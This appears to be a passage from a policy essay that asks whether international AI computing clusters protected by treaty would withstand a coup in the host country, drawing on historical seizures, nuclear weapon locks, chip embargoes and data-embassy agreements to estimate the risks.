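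Foreign governments have sometimes acted in time to stop a coup. In April 1996 General Lino Oviedo, the head of Paraguay's army, refused President Juan Carlos Wasmosy's order to step down and threatened a coup. Brazil, Argentina, the United States and others backed Wasmosy within hours, and Oviedo gave up his command after about two days. *Coup D'État Prevention* notes that *The Economist* credited MERCOSUR, the regional trade bloc, with saving Paraguay from military rule. The bloc adopted its democracy clause only afterwards, so its members had no treaty text to enforce. Unlike a cluster's owners after the colonel's coup, they were acting while the president was still free and the general was still deciding what to do.

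### When the host is a great power

Every regime in the table ruled a country that depended on others for something it couldn't easily replace. If the host were the United States or China, many of the owners would depend on the host.

In June 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. That October the United States used its veto as a permanent member of the Security Council to block a resolution calling on it to comply. China faced arms embargoes and suspended loans after its soldiers killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. The embargoes lasted, but Japan resumed lending the following year.

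Other countries can punish a permanent member of the Security Council quickly. Within four days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments had blocked its access to roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. That was 25 times the value of the Iranian assets Carter froze, before adjusting for inflation, but Russia was still fighting three years later. Western governments could block the reserves because Russia kept them in other countries' currencies. The United States borrows and trades mostly in its own currency, so it has no comparable reserves for foreign central banks to freeze.

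The other founders of a cluster project could still harm the United States. Foreigners hold roughly $9 trillion of the American government's debt, and a rush to sell would raise its borrowing costs, but would also reduce the value of whatever debt the sellers still held. The founders could also close their markets to American AI products, as Forethought suggests, or forbid their citizens to work on AI projects in the United States. Each of these measures would take months to do serious damage, and an American president who had just refused to leave office could respond by imposing tariffs or withdrawing troops from Europe and Asia.

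The best hope of punishing such a president probably lies inside the country, with state governments, courts, investors and the officers who command those troops. Foreign penalties might encourage them, but might also let him present his opponents as agents of foreign governments, as Khomeini's supporters did.

### Chips and the machines that make them

Even a great power depends on other countries for advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Japanese companies supply essential chemicals and equipment, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory. These countries could threaten to cut off a regime that had seized a cluster, or to supply China instead. Forethought suggests they might make similar threats to bring the United States into a shared project.

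But an embargo stops new deliveries and leaves the installed chips running. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from faults in their memory. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, the failure rate would be about 9 per cent a year. At that rate, a captured cluster would keep 95 per cent of its chips after 30 weeks of embargo and more than half after seven years. Soldiers could also repair some machines with parts from broken ones. An embargo would therefore have little effect on a regime that needs the cluster for a week.

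The loss would become serious over several years because other countries would keep adding chips. Suppose the host holds half of the world's advanced chips, loses 9 per cent of them a year and can't make or smuggle in any more, while everyone else's stock doubles annually. Its share would fall to 31 per cent after one year, 17 per cent after two and 9 per cent after three. A secure regime that wanted to lead the world in AI would regard that as a disaster, so the threat could restrain it, but the threat would matter much less to a faction that only wanted to trace its opponents at home.

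The calculation is too favourable to the other owners when applied to the United States. American factories already make some advanced chips, and American companies design most of the leading AI chips and supply equipment that foreign factories need. ASML's machines contain a light source built in San Diego. If the Netherlands stopped its exports, Washington could cut off the parts ASML needs, and everyone's stock might then stop growing while the United States had the largest.

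The embargo threat is also harder to carry out because Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, so the founders could cut off much of the machinery and memory but would need Taiwan's agreement to cut off the finished chips. Taiwan relies on American support against a possible Chinese attack, so joining an embargo against whoever controlled the American armed forces would be an enormous risk.

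China is easier to cut off, and other countries already withhold much of what they could. The United States has restricted China's purchases of advanced AI chips since October 2022, although it later relaxed some limits, and the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine there. Chinese companies have responded by developing their own chips and equipment. The owners of a cluster in China would have few supplies left to withhold, much as ECOWAS had few penalties left to impose for the siege in Niamey. If China joined a shared project and began to receive advanced chips as a member, the owners could threaten to stop deliveries, but the chips already delivered would still be in China.

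## Whether hosts seize facilities that are worth having

A captured embassy is of little use to most regimes, because once the people inside have left, it is only an office building and its contents. A regime has more reason to seize a working facility, because it can keep the facility running. Several valuable foreign-owned or shared facilities were in countries where soldiers or revolutionaries took power or tried to, and what happened to them is better evidence about a cluster than the siege of an embassy.

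### The Suez Canal and the listening posts in Iran

The Suez Canal Company, based in Paris, ran the canal under an Egyptian concession due to expire in 1968. The British government held about 44 per cent of the shares, and French investors held most of the rest. Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president, had led the officers who took power in a coup in 1952. On 26 July 1956, a week after the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for a dam at Aswan, he announced in a speech that Egypt was nationalising the company. He used the name of the canal's builder, Ferdinand de Lesseps, as a signal, and Egyptian teams took over the company's offices while he was still speaking. His decree promised the shareholders compensation and threatened employees with prison if they left their posts.

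Britain and France punished Egypt for seizing the Suez Canal more harshly than anyone is likely to punish a host for seizing a cluster. Britain froze Egypt's sterling accounts within two days of the seizure. Three months later, Britain and France invaded under a plan they had made with Israel. They withdrew because the United States opposed the invasion and refused to support the British pound. Egypt kept the canal and agreed in 1958 to pay the canal company's shareholders 28.3 million Egyptian pounds.

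The owners had also expected the canal to fail without them, since most of the pilots who guided ships through it were foreigners. In mid-September Egypt let those pilots leave. Egyptians and new recruits from other countries replaced them, and the ships kept moving.

Nasser's seizure of the Suez Canal Company in 1956 doesn't test inviolability, because the company had a concession rather than protected premises, and Nasser promised to respect the 1888 treaty on free passage. He was also secure in power by then. But the owners of a computing cluster could overestimate how hard their engineers are to replace, as the company did with its pilots, and a ruler may accept a heavy penalty for a facility that will earn him money for decades.

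Iran's revolutionaries gained much less from the American facilities in their country. CIA posts at Behshahr, near the Caspian Sea, and at Kabkan, in the north-east, recorded signals from Soviet missile tests. Washington used the recordings to check whether the Soviet Union was keeping to arms control limits. The Americans abandoned Behshahr as the Shah's government collapsed. At Kabkan, in late February 1979, Iranian employees whose wages were overdue held about 20 American technicians until the US embassy sent the money. The technicians then went home, and the United States lost the post.

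The revolutionaries had little interest in the performance of Soviet missiles, and the people who could interpret the signals worked in America. If a cluster were seized with the same result, the regime would hold machines it couldn't use, so the safeguard would have succeeded even though the owners lost the building. Kabkan also suggests that owners should be able to pay local staff through banks outside the host's control, because staff might open the gate if their salaries stopped, whatever they thought of the coup.

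### Nuclear weapons on foreign soil

In April 1961 French scientists had a nuclear device ready for testing in the Algerian Sahara when four French generals, who opposed Algerian independence, seized Algiers. The scientists detonated it on 25 April, and the revolt collapsed within a day. Arms Control Wonk (2012) repeats the story that they rushed the test to keep a working weapon from the generals, but the story may not be true. According to OODA Loop's *When Armies Divide*, a notice of Brian Jenkins's short book about the episode, Jenkins asks whether the generals wanted the device and whether France brought the test forward. If the story is right, the scientists kept the device from the generals by destroying it, as a cluster's staff might erase the keys to a model before the forces sent to seize it arrived.

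The next five years at the French test sites provide more useful evidence. The Evian Accords, which ended the Algerian war in 1962, let France keep the sites until 1967. Jadaliyya reports that France conducted 11 of its 13 underground tests there after Algeria became independent. In June 1965 Colonel Houari Boumédiène, the defence minister, overthrew President Ahmed Ben Bella. France carried out three more tests under Boumédiène's government, the last in February 1966, before moving its programme to the Pacific.

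Just after seizing power, Colonel Boumédiène left a French nuclear site in Algeria alone while an agreement that predated his rule protected it. The agreement may have restrained him, but he had other reasons to leave the site alone. French troops held it, Algeria needed French aid and customers for its oil, and the French were about to leave anyway. In 1971, when he was secure in power, he took majority control of the French oil companies in Algeria. The oil would bring in money for as long as it lasted, and Algerians could learn to run the wells.

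The coup that came closest to a foreign stock of weapons was in Turkey. Incirlik air base, in southern Turkey, houses a wing of the Turkish air force alongside American forces. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (Woolf, 2016) cites unofficial reports that the Americans stored about 50 B61 nuclear bombs there. On the night of 15 July 2016, when part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Erdoğan, a Turkish tanker took off from Incirlik to refuel the jets that would bomb parliament. The base's Turkish commander later walked across the tarmac to beg the Americans for asylum, according to *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016). They refused, and the Turkish authorities arrested him.

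The plotters therefore used the Turkish part of a shared base and seem to have left the American part alone. Fighter Sweep quotes a spokesman for the US military command in Europe, who denied that there had been chaos and said nobody had tried to challenge American control of American assets.

Turkey's elected government carried out the siege of Incirlik. It closed the airspace to military aircraft, sealed off the base for several hours and cut its electricity for nearly a week, while the base ran on backup generators, as WGBH's *Power finally restored at Turkey's key air base for US operations* (2017) reported. The Pentagon said it would have to make adjustments only if the cut lasted a long time, according to Business Insider's *50 H-bombs are 'waiting to be used or misused'*. A large AI cluster would be much harder to run on generators, because it can use as much electricity as a city.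 If the plotters had been running a cluster at Incirlik, this would have helped Erdoğan, since a lawful government that still controls the power station can stop the machines without storming the building.

### What the coded locks add

Woolf, in a passage that the Belfer Center quotes, describes the bombs at Incirlik as stored in underground vaults inside aircraft shelters, protected by double fences, cameras and American guards. The bombs are about 12 feet long and hard to move without the right equipment. They also reportedly have permissive action links, coded switches inside the weapon that prevent anyone without the code from arming it. Some versions lock the weapon after several wrong codes.

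The United States developed these locks because it worried about its allies. In 1960, members of Congress toured bases in Europe and found American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft, with very little to stop the host's forces from using them. President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in NATO countries in 1962. The United States already had agreements with the hosts and its own soldiers stationed with the weapons, but it wanted a barrier that would still work if both failed.

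Experts disagreed about whether the locks on the weapons in Turkey were good enough. Business Insider noted that the locks' design was decades old. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the weapons were safe, while the Stimson Center questioned whether they should stay there.

The evidence goes back further than the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey. The United States had nuclear weapons in Greece when a group of colonels took power in 1967, in South Korea when Chun Doo-hwan seized control of the army in 1979, and in Turkey when the generals took over in 1980. There is no public evidence that any of them tried to take the bombs. Locks, American guards and the juntas' wish for American support may all have contributed to that. The juntas also had little use for the bombs, because nuclear weapons don't help a new regime find and arrest the leaders it is overthrowing. A cluster might,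 so these cases don't by themselves show that a junta would leave one alone.

The locks used on bombs also don't transfer perfectly to clusters. A bomb can deter an enemy without ever being unlocked, but a cluster's owners have to unlock the model to use it, so they would need expiring licences as well as a code.

### Which companies governments expropriate

Political scientists have studied a larger set of seizures, in which governments took over foreign companies. Quan Li (2009), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and Expropriation of Foreign Direct Investment*, examined 63 developing countries between 1960 and 1990 and found that autocracies expropriated more than democracies. Li argues that a leader who faces few checks is free to take a company, and that a leader who may not stay in office long gains from taking it now and leaves a successor to suffer when investors stay away.

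The colonel's superiors have just removed the checks on their power and may lose that power within a month, so Li's argument suggests that they would be likely to seize a cluster. But his study is only indirect evidence about them, because few of the governments in it had just seized power, and it groups settled one-party states with new juntas as autocracies. Most of the companies in the study also had no treaty that made their premises inviolable.

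The economist Raymond Vernon, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), explained why companies become more vulnerable after they invest. A host has to offer good terms to attract a mine, but once the mine is built, the company can't move it, and the host can demand more or seize it. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Later research found that governments were less inclined to take factories that relied on a steady supply of technology from the parent company, because the factories were worth much less without it.

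This pattern fits Suez and the listening posts, because Egypt could run the canal it took, while Iran couldn't run the posts. A cluster falls between a mine and a high-technology factory. Its owners can't easily remove the chips once they are installed, but new models, software updates and spare parts keep arriving from abroad. As with a chip embargo, losing those supplies would matter only to a regime that planned to use the cluster for years.

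### Agreements for a uranium store and a server room

Two existing treaties protect technical sites much as a cluster's owners would want. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a store of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that can't buy reactor fuel on the market. The host agreement is in IAEA's *Accord entre l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique et le gouvernement* (2017), with an English translation in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016). Estonia keeps government data and systems in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, under a treaty that Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017) put before Luxembourg's parliament.

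| | Uranium store in Kazakhstan | Estonian data embassy |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Needs the IAEA Director General's consent, except for regulatory inspection, the operator's work and emergencies | Needs Estonia's approval, which the treaty presumes in a fire or other emergency |
| Property | Immune from search, requisition, confiscation and expropriation | Equipment immune from legal process; data inviolable as Estonian archives |
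| Outside protection | Kazakh police or other guards | Luxembourg, to the standard it applies to itself |
| Disputes | Three arbitrators | Three arbitrators |
| Ending the agreement | Ten-year terms that renew automatically, unless either side gives a year's notice | 24 months' notice |

The Kazakh agreement fills one of the gaps in the 1946 convention. It commits the authorities to help supply electricity and other services, and if the supply fails, they must treat the IAEA's needs as equal to those of the most important state institutions. It also gives the IAEA the right to install equipment to protect the store against forcible seizure, and Kazakhstan must help operate that equipment. The owners of a cluster could cite that clause as a precedent for putting locks on their chips. If a breach by Kazakhstan forces the IAEA to move the store abroad, Kazakhstan must pay for the move.

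Other parts of the agreement would be dangerous to copy. Kazakhstan may enter the store without consent when an emergency requiring urgent action occurs or threatens, and a junta could easily declare one. A Kazakh company, the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, runs the store under a contract with the IAEA. The agreement protects foreign IAEA officials from arrest, but officials who are Kazakh citizens have immunity only for their official acts and papers. The same terms would leave a cluster's local engineers at risk of arrest.

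Luxembourg's treaty gives no one personal immunity. Luxembourg's government told parliament that the site was not legally an embassy, although many of its privileges came from the Vienna Convention. Euronews (2019) quoted Patrick Houtsch, who directed the government's computing centre, as calling the immunity "the innovative part". The treaty provides for the collapse of Estonia's government but not Luxembourg's. If the agreement ends and nobody can identify Estonia's authorised representative, Luxembourg must guard the data as carefully as its own archives until a legal representative appears.

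Neither site has faced an unlawful host regime. Kazakhstan came closer in January 2022, when protests turned violent and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev brought in Russian-led troops to put down what he called an attempted coup. His government survived, and there were no reports of interference with the uranium. The head of the IAEA toured the store the following year, and World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan and IAEA agreement to strengthen nuclear cooperation* (2023) still described it as the only one of its kind in the world.

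Few usurpers would want what these facilities hold. The low-enriched uranium stored in Kazakhstan can't fuel a bomb without further enrichment, and Kazakhstan already mines more uranium than any other country. Estonia's servers in Luxembourg mostly hold copies of records Estonia also keeps at home, and Estonia controls the encryption. These treaties have held where the host would gain very little by breaching them, so we can't tell from them how well the same words would protect something a regime badly wanted.

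### Digital embassies

Governments and advisers are now extending the model from stored data to working AI systems. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) sets out four tiers, from keeping backups abroad to using foreign computing power for AI that a state can't run at home. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) compares two legal foundations for such sites, a treaty like Estonia's and a host-country law for foreign customers in general. Bahrain has such a law. Saudi Arabia has drafted one with three kinds of site, ranging from premises under the guest country's law alone to shared systems that process foreign work under foreign legal authority.

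The host's own law is quicker to arrange than a treaty, but a usurper can repeal it by decree. The Saudi draft would require treaties with guest governments for some sites, and those treaties would still bind the state after a coup. Nighat describes Saudi Arabia and Bahrain as sellers of sovereignty, which hope to gain money and influence by offering other countries neutral ground. Such a host would lose customers if it broke into a site, but a faction fighting to survive would probably not consider that loss.

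Both frameworks recommend technical protection as well as legal promises. The World Economic Forum wants hosts to allow encryption for which no intermediary holds a key, and guests to be able to move their work elsewhere. The Tony Blair Institute says that states should never hand over control of encryption and access, and that they should rehearse for cyberattacks, sanctions and armed conflict, but it does not list a coup in the host country among the events to rehearse for.

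### What the soldiers would be able to use

How useful a captured cluster is depends on whether the colonel gets the chips, the model weights and people who can operate them. Nobody has measured how long a regime would need to start using each combination, so the times in the table are rough guesses. They assume that no licence or remote switch stops the chips from working.

| What the regime captures | Likely first use | Rough delay |
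|---|---|---|
| Chips, with the weights erased or locked | Running a model that anyone can download | Days |
| Chips, and enough time to train a model | Its own advanced model | Months |
| Chips and readable weights, but no willing staff | The owners' model, once other engineers have learned the system | Days to weeks |
| Chips, weights and staff, with the system running | The owners' model | Minutes to hours |

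A downloaded model may be enough for hunting opponents. Suppose the regime wants to read the messages of a million people, and each produces about 5,000 tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one). A model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion calculations to process a token, so the job takes 700 million trillion calculations a day. A chip performing 200 trillion useful calculations a second, about a fifth of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H100, would do about 17 million trillion a day. The regime would need roughly 40 chips, or about 800 to read the messages of 20 million people.

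These numbers leave out the work of collecting the messages, and a regime that trusted the results would make many false arrests. But a cluster of 10,000 chips would still be enough for this job if nine tenths of the chips had stopped working.

Training an advanced model takes much longer. Meta used about 38 trillion trillion calculations to train the largest version of Llama 3. At around 400 trillion useful calculations a second for each of its 16,384 chips, that works out to 67 days. Ten times as many chips could in theory do it in about a week, but the regime would first have to gather the data, write the software and get through some failed attempts. A regime that had already won might try this, but a faction in the middle of a coup would not.

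The weights are the easiest part to carry away. If a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, the file would fit on a single drive, and an ordinary connection of 10 gigabits a second would copy it in about 13 minutes. The regime could then run the model on a few servers elsewhere. Smugglers can carry some of Nvidia's chips, but Cerebras makes one that is much harder to steal, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

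A lack of willing staff may delay the regime less than the owners hope. Thousands of engineers know how to run large models on standard chips, just as pilots from outside the Suez Canal Company could learn the canal. The delay would be longer if the owners used unusual hardware and kept the passwords and instructions abroad. There would be almost no delay if a ministry already had accounts on the system, because its officials could keep using it until somebody cut off their access.

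### Legal control and actual control

Someone outside the country may be able to cut off a seized data centre, because its operator is often foreign. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. Projects with American operators made up 18 per cent of the total number but 48 per cent of the total investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment was 56 per cent. These figures are approximate because the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing power and could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the total value.

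A government can claim legal authority over a data centre that is on its territory or run by one of its companies. Richardson and colleagues stress that neither claim amounts to control, which depends on whether the government can enforce its orders and whether the company cooperates.

An operator can disable services remotely, as Microsoft did in September 2025. The Guardian had reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. After investigating, Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services, though the Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data elsewhere. The unit was a customer and did not physically control the servers. A regime that held the building could disconnect it from the operator's network, and then only the controls inside the machines would still work.

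If a junta captured a data centre, its owners could also disable it by force as a last resort. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. Brookings points out that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling or its transformers, and warns that no agreement with a host can guarantee a site's physical safety. Owners who attacked their own site would risk killing their engineers and starting a war, so force would be a poor substitute for a lock, and no owner would attempt it if the host were the United States.

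### How much computing power the host has elsewhere

A faction that already controls many chips has less reason to raid a protected cluster. If the cluster contains 10 per cent of the country's computing power and the faction controls the rest, seizing it would increase the faction's computing power by only 11 per cent, whereas if the cluster contains 90 per cent, the faction would have ten times as much computing power as before.

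Suppose that the faction already controls all the unprotected chips, and that each doubling of its computing power adds 5 percentage points to its chance of winning. The 5-point figure is invented.

| Protected share of the host's computing power | What a raid multiplies the faction's computing power by | Added chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1 point |
| 50% | 2 | 5 points |
| 90% | 10 | 17 points |
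| 99% | 100 | 33 points |

With the starting values in the earlier model of the faction's decision, the expected penalty deterred a breach if the cluster added less than about 7 points. On these numbers, the cluster is safe if it holds less than about 60 per cent of the host's computing power.

If the protected cluster holds only a small share of the country's chips, the faction stays out of it because it has enough chips elsewhere to do what it wants. The treaty would then never be violated, but the regime would still use AI to keep power. To prevent that, the owners have to bring most of the country's chips under protection, which makes the cluster so valuable that the expected penalty no longer deters a raid. The proposal therefore works only if the owners make captured chips useless or greatly raise the penalty.

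Protecting even a very large share of a country's chips may not be enough. If a country with 100,000 chips protected 99 per cent of them, 1,000 would remain unprotected, and roughly 800 are enough to read the messages of 20 million people. So protected clusters can't do much to prevent surveillance with ordinary models. They could matter more for work that needs a model nobody else has, such as hacking the army's communications or planning operations better than any general could.

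The United States has far more chips outside any proposed project than a faction would need for surveillance. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that the country holds 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity. Even under Forethought's plan, American companies would keep enormous numbers of chips for work other than training the most advanced models. An American faction would raid the project's data centres mainly for the weights of its newest model.

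Those weights would be more useful to a faction that had chips elsewhere, because it would not need to hold the building or persuade the staff to work for it. One person with the right access could copy the file in fifteen minutes, and the faction could run the model that evening on machines that no treaty covers. In a country with few other chips, a thief would have nowhere at home to run the model on a large scale, so the owners should worry more about soldiers who stay and use the cluster. In a country with many other chips, like the United States, the owners should worry most about whether the weights are ever readable in one place.
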